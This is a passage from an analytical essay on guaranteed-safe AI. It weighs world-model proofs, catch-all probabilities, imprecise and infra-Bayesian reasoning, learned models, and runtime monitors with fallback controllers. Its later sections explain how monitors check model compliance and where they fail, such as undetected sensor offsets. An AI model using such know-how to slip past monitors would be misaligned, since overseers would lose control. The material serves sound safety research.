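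The proposal is neat because it replaces a theory of persuasion with one number, N. But nobody knows what N is, as the person who proposed it admitted. They also suspected that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute would be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, in which case a single N isn't enough. Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 1,000 bits is about 200 words. The proposal also limits the system to questions with one provably correct answer, which excludes essays, advice and conversation.

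### The charge that such models are useless

Widening the error bound makes the coverage premise easier to satisfy but the verification premise harder. A rule that allows the next level to be any number covers every tank, but a verifier can prove nothing about overflow from it. Allowing only one exact level makes the proof easy, but the rule is then almost certainly false of any real tank. The tank model with w = 3 lies between these extremes, and the dispute is over whether models of dangerous AI systems and their surroundings have any such middle ground.

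Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather that person worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. In a reply to Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be non-vacuous.

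He didn't argue there that the middle ground is always empty, and for bridges and tanks it isn't. A better argument for his view is that caution doesn't help when the model doesn't distinguish harmless things from harmful ones. For example, a gatekeeper might decide which programs may run on a company's servers, where some programs are safe and others contain a security hole that nobody has noticed. If the two kinds look the same in the gatekeeper's model, it must either allow both or block both, and blocking both means no program runs. To separate them, the model has to contain much of what a skilled attacker knows.

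The gatekeeper could require a proof with each program, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest. This helps with any kind of security hole that somebody can specify, such as writing outside a program's own memory, but not with one that depends on something the model leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to people who think the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios assume an AI system that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, and they argue that if a system can do that, good enough models of the world must be possible. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to predict at all. However, a system could carry out a plan by predicting only that plan's consequences and correcting its mistakes along the way, whereas a sound model has to cover every plan the system might choose.

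The loss from caution therefore has to be assessed case by case. The two cases below have been argued in some detail, and researchers measured the loss in one of them.

### Robots that freeze

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem. When a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives one explanation, an "uncertainty explosion". The planner predicts cautiously where each pedestrian might go, and together the predictions cover the whole floor.

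Better predictions would shrink the area each person might occupy, but Trautman and Krause did not think this would cure freezing. In their abstract, they report that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" it. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone in a dense crowd would walk if it weren't there might find no gap, because often there isn't one until somebody moves aside. People get through because others make room for them. The planners that froze had variables for the robot and for the pedestrians, but did not model how the robot's movements affected the pedestrians'.

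Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013) by having a robot travel 6 metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The diners had no instructions beyond signs at the door warning of filming and a robot. Early on, they barely noticed the robot, so the team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs using five steering methods.

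| Steering | What it assumes about people | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | They move independently of the robot | 63% of 126 |
| Cooperative planner | They and the robot make room for each other | 28% of 89 |
| Cooperative planner with destinations | As above, and they head for places such as the pizza counter | 19% of 108 |
| Reactive planner | Their positions can be predicted half a second ahead | None, by design |
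| Human operator | – | None, by design |

A run counted as unsafe if a supervisor had to stop the robot because it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. This measure depends on the judgement of the supervisor, who walked within a few metres of the robot and probably affected how the crowd behaved. The team was also testing its own cooperative planners against alternatives it had chosen. These problems probably can't explain the whole gap between 63% and 19%, but the exact ratio isn't very reliable.

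The reactive planner comes closest to a disturbance bound. It drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 metres a second and looked half a second ahead, the time it needed to stop. If a speed carried too high a chance of collision in that time, it chose a lower one. The team set the threshold so that the robot would be as bold as possible while always remaining safe. When the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre (the team regarded 1 as shoulder to shoulder), the robot stopped and waited for people to leave. Its perfect safety record in such crowds was vacuous, because a robot that never left its starting point would have had the same one.

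The non-cooperative planner found no safe path through the middle of the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions. Its excessive caution was dangerous because the planner still had to go somewhere. An over-approximate model protects people only if the system has a safe action to take when no other action passes the test. A cafeteria robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe action.

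The cooperative planners did better because they included the missing link, which is how people respond to the robot. This made the robot more useful but doesn't support a safety proof, because the planners predicted what people would most probably do, and people don't always make room. A guarantee would need a limit on how uncooperative a diner can be. The only limit certain to hold is no cooperation at all, and a robot that plans for that freezes again.

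Freezing is only the extreme case. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite earlier results in which a robot's performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, before it stopped altogether. They also work through an example in which a robot and a pedestrian meet at a doorway wide enough for both. A robot that expects the pedestrian to walk straight through, leaving no space, gives way unnecessarily. They argue that the robot has to model how a person's willingness to make room changes near the door. This is one illustrative case, but it shows that caution can reduce performance even with a single pedestrian.

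### Screening DNA without simulating a body

Andrew Dickson considers the claim that a DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need detailed measurements of a body as a starting point, and they are nowhere near having those.

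Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that we don't even know what much of the RNA in our own bodies does. Both men were responding to Tegmark and Omohundro's original proposal, not to the narrower one with an approved list.

Ammann replies that Dickson is asking for exactness when soundness would do. Predicting how many times a patient will cough would require modelling the whole body, but to guarantee that a virus won't infect anyone, it is enough to show that it can't get into a human cell. She proposes pairing each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling each pair in a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is harmless. If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, this would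 take 60,000 small simulations instead of one that covers 36 trillion cells.

This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a whole-body simulation would do. A virus that can't enter cells can't do anything that depends on entering them, so the screen doesn't need to identify those effects. But it would block every virus that can enter a human cell, including harmless ones. Ammann acknowledges that this rules out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. It would presumably also rule out live vaccines against viruses, since they work by mildly infecting some cells.

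The screen still depends on its account of how viruses enter cells, and familiar viruses show how that account could be wrong. HIV normally needs two human proteins in sequence, so a test of whether any single pairing of a viral and a human protein is enough for entry could wrongly clear it. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar, sialic acid, which is found on many surface proteins and fats. Genes encode proteins, not sugars, so a list of surface proteins taken from the human genome would omit it. Biologists know about both viruses and would design the test to catch them, but the test also has to cover ways into a cell that no known virus uses.

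A modeller can reduce this risk by having the screen block any viral protein that binds to a human cell, whether or not it can get in. Such a screen catches HIV even if the model omits the second protein. But binding is much more common than entry, and Ammann notes that a test based on binding alone would also catch many useful sequences, including drugs. She suggests building up a store of antibodies that neutralise the flagged proteins and blocking only the fragments for which no antibody can be found. That would let more medicine through, but safety would then depend on someone detecting an outbreak and getting the right antibody to patients in time, which is much harder to bound than events in a patch of membrane. She concedes that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

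Dickson also mentions that a DNA sequence could do harm without being a virus, for instance if someone inserted it directly into a cell's own DNA. Ammann's guarantee would still be true, because its specification is about viral infection. A machine using Omohundro's approved list would refuse that sequence too, unless the board had approved it, and would need no theory of viruses to do so.

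## The view that probability can be reserved for what is missing

A disturbance bound has to hold at every step, and an engineer may doubt that any bound tight enough to be useful will always hold. The engineer can instead estimate how often the model will be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification in the world model for n steps. If we have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they conclude, we should believe that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

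### A small chance of error at every step

In the tank model that allows up to 3 units of unlisted inflow, an error is a step on which more than 3 unlisted units arrive. Until that happens, the proof applies and the level stays below 98, so the probability of an overflow is at most the probability of at least one error. An overflow may be much less likely than that, because 4 unlisted units do no harm when the tank is half empty.

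Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives a probability of about 37%, and an ε of 0.000001 gives about 99.9%. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes. With the smaller ε, the probability drops to about 92% after a day, 55% after a week, and practically zero after a year. Verifying the policy again each morning doesn't help unless the engineer has learned something about the model in the meantime.

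The formula works only if ε is a conditional probability. Let εₖ be the chance of an error at step k, given that there has been no error before it. Then

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ).

If every εₖ is at most ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The errors don't have to be independent, but the chance of error at each step must be at most ε given that all earlier steps went well.

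A limit on the chance of error at each step taken by itself is much weaker. Suppose a neighbour's valve sends a surge into the tank at exactly one step in every 1,000, chosen at random. The chance of a surge at any step is 0.001, but the model is certain to be wrong once during the run, so the chance that it stays right is 0 instead of 37%. (If no surge has occurred before the last step, the conditional chance of one there is 1.) Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the old pipe exists, and that if it does, it adds 4 units at every step. The chance of an error at any step is again 0.001, but the chance that the model stays right is 99.9%, however long the run lasts.

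The formula also requires errors to be events that either happen or don't. This is clear for a model that rules some steps out, but less clear for one that only gives probabilities, since a forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't wrong just because it rains. The limit must also hold wherever the policy takes the system, and an average over ordinary operation doesn't ensure this if the policy came from a search.

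The footnote assumes ε without deriving it. If rain through the roof were the only unlisted inflow, the engineer could reasonably estimate ε from weather records. But ε has to cover every unlisted source, including the old pipe, which is in none of the engineer's records. Part of ε is therefore the probability of something the engineer hasn't thought of.

### The catch-all hypothesis

In his 1970 account of scientific inference, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony made room for missing theories by adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list of competing theories. This is the hypothesis that none of the stated theories is true. Without it, a scientist whose probabilities add up to 1 is claiming that the list is complete.

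A safety argument can use the catch-all in the same way. Let c be its probability, and let δ be the proven limit on the chance of a violation if the model is right. If the engineer knows nothing about what happens when the model is wrong, the chance of a violation could be as high as

(1 − c) × δ + c.

With c at 1% and δ at one in a million, the total is about 1.0001%. A proof a thousand times stronger lowers it to about 1.0000001%. Once δ is well below c, a better proof barely changes the total, which depends almost entirely on c, a figure that came from the engineer's judgement.

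Evidence should improve the probability reserved for what is missing, but the catch-all makes no predictions for evidence to test. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard thought "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses". Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", but admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be vague. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else".

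The difficulty is easy to see in numbers. Suppose the engineer gives the tank model a probability of 0.99 and the catch-all 0.01. One day the tank drains 2 units in a step instead of 3. The model allows this only as a rare slip of the sensor, with probability 0.001. Let q be the probability of the same observation under the catch-all. By Bayes' rule, the catch-all's new probability is

0.01q ÷ (0.01q + 0.99 × 0.001).

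If q is 0.001, the probability of the catch-all stays at 1%. If q is 0.1, it rises to about 50%, and if q is 1, to about 91%. Nothing in the phrase "something else" favours any of these values. The hypothesis that an old pipe adds 1 unit a step predicts a drop of exactly 2, so the engineer can test it. But the engineer has to think of a pipe first.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, question the shortcut of considering only the most probable alternatives on the grounds that the rest are too improbable to matter. A theory with a negligible prior probability can become the most probable one after an observation. Suppose an observation has a probability of one in a million under every listed theory. An unlisted theory has a prior probability of only one in 10,000 but gives the observation a probability of one half. The listed theories together contribute about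 0.000001 to the observation's total probability and the unlisted one contributes 0.00005, so after the observation the unlisted theory should have about 98% of the credence.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Uncertainty*. To make sense of "every other way the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the whole range of possibilities, and by assumption they can't describe part of it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) go further and treat possibilities that never enter anyone's imagination as outside the scope of probability judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula needs only a limit on the combined effect of such possibilities, not a probability for each, but whoever sets that limit is still making a judgement about things they cannot name.

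### Small worlds and growing awareness

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage dismissed as ridiculous the idea that people should plan their whole lives at once by considering every possible state of the world. Instead, they reason about a "small world". Someone making an omelette with five eggs already in the bowl needs to consider only whether the sixth is good or rotten. Each of those two states includes many states of the "grand world", such as those in which the gas is about to run out and those in which it isn't.

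Lumping states together does no harm if the differences within a lump don't affect the choice. But in the tank model, "the level is 91" lumps together buildings with the old pipe and buildings without it. The probability of the next level, given 91, should be an average over both kinds, and an engineer who has never thought of the pipe can't take that average. Savage admitted that he could not give rules for choosing a good small world, and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience.

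Steele and Stefánsson describe two ways a small world can grow. In one of their examples, a tenant deciding whether to buy a home considers two possibilities, that the rent will go up or that it won't. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell the flat. This is an expansion, because it adds a case that neither possibility covers. If the tenant also realises that interest rates might change, this is a refinement, because it splits the existing cases into finer ones.

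Ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for expansion. It can remove possibilities and rescale the ones that are left, but it cannot add any. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule that runs in the opposite direction, by taking probability from the old possibilities in proportion and giving it to the new one. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, and P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, then

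P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B).

Suppose the tenant first thought there was a 60% chance that the rent would go up, and now thinks there is a 20% chance of a sale.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent goes up | 60% | 48% |
| Rent stays the same or falls | 40% | 32% |
| Landlord sells | Not considered | 20% |

The rent is still one and a half times as likely to go up as not. The tenant has to supply the 20%, and the rule then gives the 48% and the 32%.

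The same rule covers a possibility that someone could describe but had given zero probability. Karni and Vierø illustrate this with the French doctors who worked on the Panama Canal. To keep ants off hospital beds, the doctors stood the legs in bowls of water, where the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred. In this theory, a state of the world assigns a consequence to every action. With two actions (bowls or no bowls) and two consequences (fever or no fever), there are 2² = 4 states, including one in which patients catch fever only if there are bowls. The doctors in effect gave that state a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no number of fever cases could have raised it. If someone discovers a third consequence, the number of states grows from 4 to 3² = 9.

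The doctors missed a link between two things that were in plain view, as in the two-tank model. Their omission also shows that a precaution against a listed hazard can increase an unlisted one.

Reverse Bayesianism is too strict as a general rule. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. An affair seems far more likely than ordinary friendship. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility shifts some probability from the affair to friendship, so the ratio between the old possibilities changes, which seems rational. An engineer who is fairly sure that a damp patch beside the tank comes from a crack and not from condensation might make a similar shift when someone mentions old pipes. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the theory in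 another way, by letting a discovery rule out states that had seemed possible.

These rules apply after a discovery, but a safety argument needs a probability before it. Steele and Stefánsson think that people can sensibly expect to discover something without knowing what. For example, the proponents of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet admit that the consequences go beyond current science. Steele and Stefánsson would let such a person use a modest catch-all, which stands only for whatever they suspect they have left out. They note that the economists Grant and Quiggin base its probability on the person's past experience of overlooking things. Karni and Vierø (2014) likewise model beliefs about the chance of discovering consequences that nobody can yet imagine. Such beliefs can therefore be rational, but past surprises may not be a good guide to the next one, especially for a new kind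 of machine.

### Sets of distributions

If nobody can justify a single probability for the catch-all, it may be better not to choose one. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley represented uncertainty by a lower and an upper probability. The lower one is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and the upper one is the least for which they would sell the same bet. A person may set both at 0.5 for a coin they know well, but set them far apart for a new machine they know nothing about. Each pair corresponds to a set of probability distributions that the person has not ruled out.

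A cautious way to choose an action is to calculate each one's expected value under every distribution in the set and take the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose the tank earns 1 unit of money a day and an overflow costs 100. Hiring an operator cuts the earnings to 0.6 but prevents nine out of ten overflows. The table gives the expected value of each option, or its lowest expected value where there is a set of distributions.

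| Option | Chance of overflow without an operator is 0.2% | Any chance up to 4% | Any chance at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without an operator | 0.8 | −3 | −99 |
| Run with an operator | 0.58 | 0.2 | −9.4 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An owner who settles on 0.2% runs the tank without an operator. An owner who accepts that the figure could be anything up to 4% hires an operator, and one who accepts every possible figure shuts the tank down. The last column is the same case as the over-cautious robot, which stops because no action passes its test. A set of figures represents the owner's uncertainty better than a single number, but it is useful only if something limits which figures it includes.

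Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, use a set of probability assignments to characterise the catch-all, so they don't have to invent a value for the probability of an observation given "something else". In the earlier example, letting q range from 0 to 1 puts the catch-all's new probability between 0 and 91%, which accurately reflects how little the observation establishes without a rival theory. When someone proposes a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn divide the old catch-all into that theory and a new catch-all, and keep the ratios among the old theories, as reverse Bayesianism does. Karni and Vierø's survey of earlier work includes a related result by Kochov, in which a person who knows that their list of possibilities may be incomplete ends up with a set of priors rather than a single one.

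Dalrymple and colleagues' formula is also a claim about a set of distributions, those in which the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε, whatever has happened so far. These distributions may differ in every other way, including in what causes the errors. The lowest probability of an error-free run of n steps under any of them is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer can calculate this without knowing what the errors would be, but still has to get the value of ε from somewhere. The disturbance bound is the special case in which ε is zero.

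### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into a theory of learning they call infra-Bayesianism, in a series of posts that began in 2020. They started by rejecting, as Wenmackers and Romeijn do, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration. A learner that is a small part of the world can hardly satisfy this assumption, because it cannot store a hypothesis that describes the whole world exactly.

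An ordinary hypothesis can lose to a rival even when it is right about the part that matters. Suppose a machine prints digits in pairs. The first digit comes from a process that nobody understands and happens to be 1 in the first 40 pairs. The second is always 0. Hypothesis A is right about the second digit and treats the first as a coin flip. Hypothesis B gives the first digit a 99% chance of being 1, but wrongly gives the second only a 60% chance of being 0. Each pair has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under B. After 40 pairs, a Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two favours B by nearly 1,000 to 1, and so thinks the next second digit has about a 40% chance of being 1, although it never is. A lost because a probability distribution has to cover every digit, including those its author knew nothing about.

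An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which every second digit of a sequence is 0. It constrains part of the world and leaves the rest open. The learner judges an action by the worst distribution in the set, which Kosoy and Appel picture as chosen by an adversary named Murphy. The learner therefore accepts a bet that every second digit is 0, which pays in full even in the worst case, and declines bets on the other digits, which may pay nothing.

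Learning from new evidence is harder with sets of distributions. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws a ball and wins if it is yellow, and can also name either red or black as a second winning colour. Naming black is better because it guarantees a 60 in 90 chance of winning, while naming red guarantees only 30 in 90. Suppose the player learns before choosing that the ball isn't yellow. If they simply update every distribution in the set, red has a chance of at least one third and black may have none, so they switch to red. Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this reversal by also counting, for each distribution, the value the player would have collected from the case the evidence ruled out. The distributions that make black rare also made yellow common, so with that value included, black is again the better choice.

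For the tank, a hypothesis of this kind could specify how the drain works and leave every other flow open. It would be true whether or not the old pipe is there, even if its author had never thought about pipes, which is an advantage over a single prior. But if every other flow is open, the worst case is a flood that no controller could prevent, so every action has the same worst case and the learner has no reason to prefer one to another. To give the learner any guidance, the author has to assume a limit on the other flows, such as 3 units a step, and that assumption can be false. The author also has to state what counts as a loss. If the losses include overflows but not poisoned wells, Murphy can poison the well without increasing the learner's loss.

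ARIA's thesis of May 2026 calls for a framework that can represent both Bayesian uncertainty and "Knightian" uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability. It also lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way the programme should extend what engineers can verify.

### Theories that a machine learns from data

So far a person has written the hypotheses. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed that a machine-learning system generate them and weigh them against the evidence. For a theory T and data D, Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability P(T | D) proportional to P(D | T) × P(T). A theory can be a whole causal model with its own variables, so the system could propose one in which something unseen adds water to the tank, even if no engineer had suggested it.

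Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a rich collection of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two approximations. One trains a neural network to sample theories with roughly their posterior probabilities. The other writes theories as probabilistic programs and revises a population of them as data arrive. Both get closer to the true posterior with more computation, and developers can keep training the network while the system is in use. Developers can also favour theories that keep their meaning when translated into ordinary language and back, so that people can inspect them. Bengio would use the result cautiously, judging an action by the most alarming theory that remains plausible given the data rather than by the average.

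This is probably the best available answer to the complaint that somebody has to think of everything. It replaces a short list with a language in which a machine can write an enormous number of theories. Learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. This approach avoids that fault because theories that agree on the old data may disagree about a new situation.

But more computation brings the system closer to the posterior, which may still be far from the truth. Suppose the old pipe flows only after heavy rain and the log covers a dry summer. The theory with no pipe and the theory with a rain-fed pipe give the log the same probability, so

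P(no pipe | D) ÷ P(rain-fed pipe | D) = P(no pipe) ÷ P(rain-fed pipe).

The data cancel out, so the system's view of the pipe stays at its prior. If the prior favours simple theories, as most do, it counts against the pipe. Bengio's caution helps if the rain-fed theory still has enough probability to count as plausible. It can't help if the language can't express the theory, because the theory's probability is then zero and stays there.

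Many learned models compress the history of observations into an internal state instead of keeping a collection of theories. The state is trained to predict what the task requires, often a reward, the score that the system learns to maximise. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing what it observes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of risks and defences, points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the system needs to act safely. It distinguishes a state sufficient for the task from one sufficient for safety.

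If the model compresses histories h₁ and h₂ into the same internal state, any policy that sees only that state must treat them alike. If the only safe action after h₁ is to stop the pump and the only safe action after h₂ is to keep it running, no such policy is safe after both, however much reward it earns. A model of the tank that learns to predict how much water the plant delivers might use the same state for a sound tank and for one that has begun to leak a little toxic water into the ground, since the deliveries are almost the same. The sensors may have recorded the difference before the model discarded it, in which case the training process has omitted a variable that the data contained.

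Developers can train the model to predict safety costs as well as reward, so that training favors keeping the variables those costs depend on. This works for overflows, which the plant records as accidents, but not for the leak until somebody tests the groundwater and enters the result as a cost.

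## The view that departures from the model can be caught during operation

An engineer has to choose a disturbance bound, or a probability that the model is wrong, before the system starts running. Once the system is running, the engineer can compare the model with what happens. Ammann suggests that the table-tennis robot could make this comparison and switch to a backup controller whenever real balls depart from the simulated ones. She describes a similar safeguard for guaranteed safe AI, in which operators would respond to an anomaly by disabling the AI system or replacing it with a trustworthy backup.

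The component that makes the comparison is a runtime monitor, and it works in a cycle:

1. Before each step, the monitor uses the model to calculate the range of readings that the step could produce.
2. The system acts, and its sensors report the result.
3. The monitor compares the readings with the range.
4. If a reading is outside the range, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller that is there only to keep the system safe.

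### Staying where the fallback can recover

Engineers first used fallback controllers to guard against bad controllers rather than bad models. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an unverified advanced controller runs the system most of the time. A decision module switches to a verified baseline controller when continuing could lead to a violation. Checking that the next state is safe isn't enough, because machines have inertia. A car one metre from a wall at full speed is undamaged, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The engineer therefore has to identify the states the baseline controller can recover from and prove that it can. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no direct way to build a verified baseline controller when the system's equations are nonlinear.

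Their black-box variant requires no proof about either controller. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller extends it into a plan, such as "make this turn, then pull over and stop". The decision module uses the model to check whether the whole plan, with its last command repeated forever, is safe under every disturbance the model allows. If so, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, it carries out the next command in the last plan it stored.

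In the tank model that allows up to 3 units of unlisted inflow, suppose the level is 92 and the advanced controller proposes adding 5 units. The baseline controller extends this to "add 5, then drain 3 at every step". The level can reach 92 + 5 + 3 = 100 and cannot rise after that, so the decision module accepts the plan. At 93 the same plan could reach 101, so the module rejects it and follows the stored plan, which is to drain. The original controller stops filling at 90, so this check lets the tank fill slightly higher.

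The safety proof is by induction. The decision module starts with a plan that is safe forever and replaces it only with another that passes the same test. Carrying out the first command of such a plan leaves a safe plan for the next step, so the system is safe in the model however bad the two controllers are. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves the system recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

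Ammann uses this architecture to answer the worry that proofs about AI systems may be feasible only over short periods. It is enough to check that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, in states from which the fallback can recover, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones, and most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

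Half a foot was enough because the aircraft were simulated, and the decision module used the same flight model to predict their paths. A real gust that the model doesn't allow for could use up the half foot. There would still be room between the aircraft, since a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but they don't consider this a heavy burden because traditional control theory needs one too. Engineers who use their architecture don't have to trust the controllers, but they still have to trust the model.

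### Deriving the checks from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for generating monitors that check whether a running system fits its verified model. If it does, the proof applies to the real system, and otherwise "all bets are off". According to Platzer, engineers use these monitors like Simplex monitors, but ModelPlex monitors check compliance with the whole model and come with proofs of their own correctness.

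One case study is a water tank with level x and maximum m. The controller may set the flow f to anything from −1 litre a second, which drains the tank, up to (m − x)/ε, where ε is the longest time between two runs of the controller. The upper limit is the flow that would just fill the tank in that time. The level changes at the rate f, and the proof shows that it stays between 0 and m.

The obvious monitor would check that the level is at most m, but by the time this check fails the tank has already overflowed. Checking the invariant, the condition that the proof shows every step preserves, is also too late, because the proof no longer covers the controller once the invariant is false. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model could have gone from the previous state to the current one. Write x for the previous level, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the current level, the flow and the time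 that has passed. The monitor's conditions are:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε;
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺;
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

Suppose m is 100, ε is 2 seconds and the previous level is 95, so the flow may be at most 2.5. If the controller sets a flow of 2 and checks again after one second, the level should be 97. A reading of 98 violates the second condition, although the tank is not yet full.

A theorem prover derives these conditions. It starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones, and simplifies it, for example by replacing the differential equation with its solution, x + ft. The prover proves in advance the resulting arithmetic that is always true, and the rest, which depends on the actual readings, becomes the monitor. This avoids mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For instance, the model sets its clock to 0 at the start of each cycle,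 so an engineer might write the condition t⁺ = 0, but the clock has advanced by the time the monitor reads it.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every observed step passes the monitor, then every observed state is safe. This repeats the argument from coverage and verification, except that the monitor checks coverage one step at a time during the actual run. The monitor can also check part of what the law of inertia assumes. An engineer can add conditions that listed constants, such as ε, have not changed, and leave irrelevant quantities, such as the water's temperature, free to vary. These conditions don't cover anything the model has no symbol for.

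Mitsch and Platzer describe two other kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any that the verified model would not allow with a safe one. A prediction monitor checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next cycle if the physics departs from the model by up to a stated limit. The prediction monitor needs this limit because no monitor can guarantee safety if the system may go arbitrarily far from the model between readings.

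Sensors are never exact, so a monitor that checked the condition x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ on a real tank would switch to the fallback almost constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the flow to the model, and derive a more tolerant monitor from it. This model lets the tank drain at any speed, even through a leak, because losing water can't cause an overflow, so the monitor would not flag a leak into groundwater.

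In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs from the model to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. They say the remaining question is whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check at runtime.

### Four faults in one tank

Suppose the engineer gives the example tank a monitor that allows up to 3 units of unlisted inflow, and a fallback controller that closes the inlet and drains 6 units a step. Each row of the table starts from a reading of 89.9 with the inlet fully open, so the monitor's range for the next reading is 94.9 to 97.9.

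| What the model omits | Next reading | Real level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant inflow of 4 | 98.9 | 98.9 | The monitor switches, and the level falls to 96.9 at the next step |
| One burst of 12 | 106.9 | 106.9 | The monitor switches after the overflow |
| Sensor reads 10 too low | 94.9 | 104.9 | The tank overflows and the monitor never switches |
| Leak of 1 unit a step | 93.9 | 93.9 | The monitor switches, but the leak continues |

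Without the monitor, the constant inflow of 4 made the tank overflow at the third step. With it, the tank is safe against any pattern of inflow up to 5 units a step. Until the monitor switches to the fallback, no more than 3 unlisted units have arrived in any step, so the level is below 98. In the step that triggers the switch, a level below 90 rises by at most 10, and a level between 90 and 98 rises by at most 2, so it stays below 100 either way. After that, the fallback removes 6 units a step and at most 5 arrive. The tank tolerates an inflow of only 5, although the fallback can drain 6, because the monitor reacts one step late.

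The burst of 12 is too big for a one-step delay. If the controller started draining at 80 instead of 90, the level would stay below 97 and the fallback would have time to work. But to choose 80, the engineer has to expect a burst of about 12. The monitor lets the engineer use a looser disturbance bound but doesn't remove the need for one.

The sensor fault is worse, because a large enough offset can exceed any safety margin. The faulty sensor's readings change exactly as predicted, and the monitor has no other readings to compare them with. An independent instrument, such as a float switch that trips at a real level of 95, would reveal the fault, but someone has to think of installing it.

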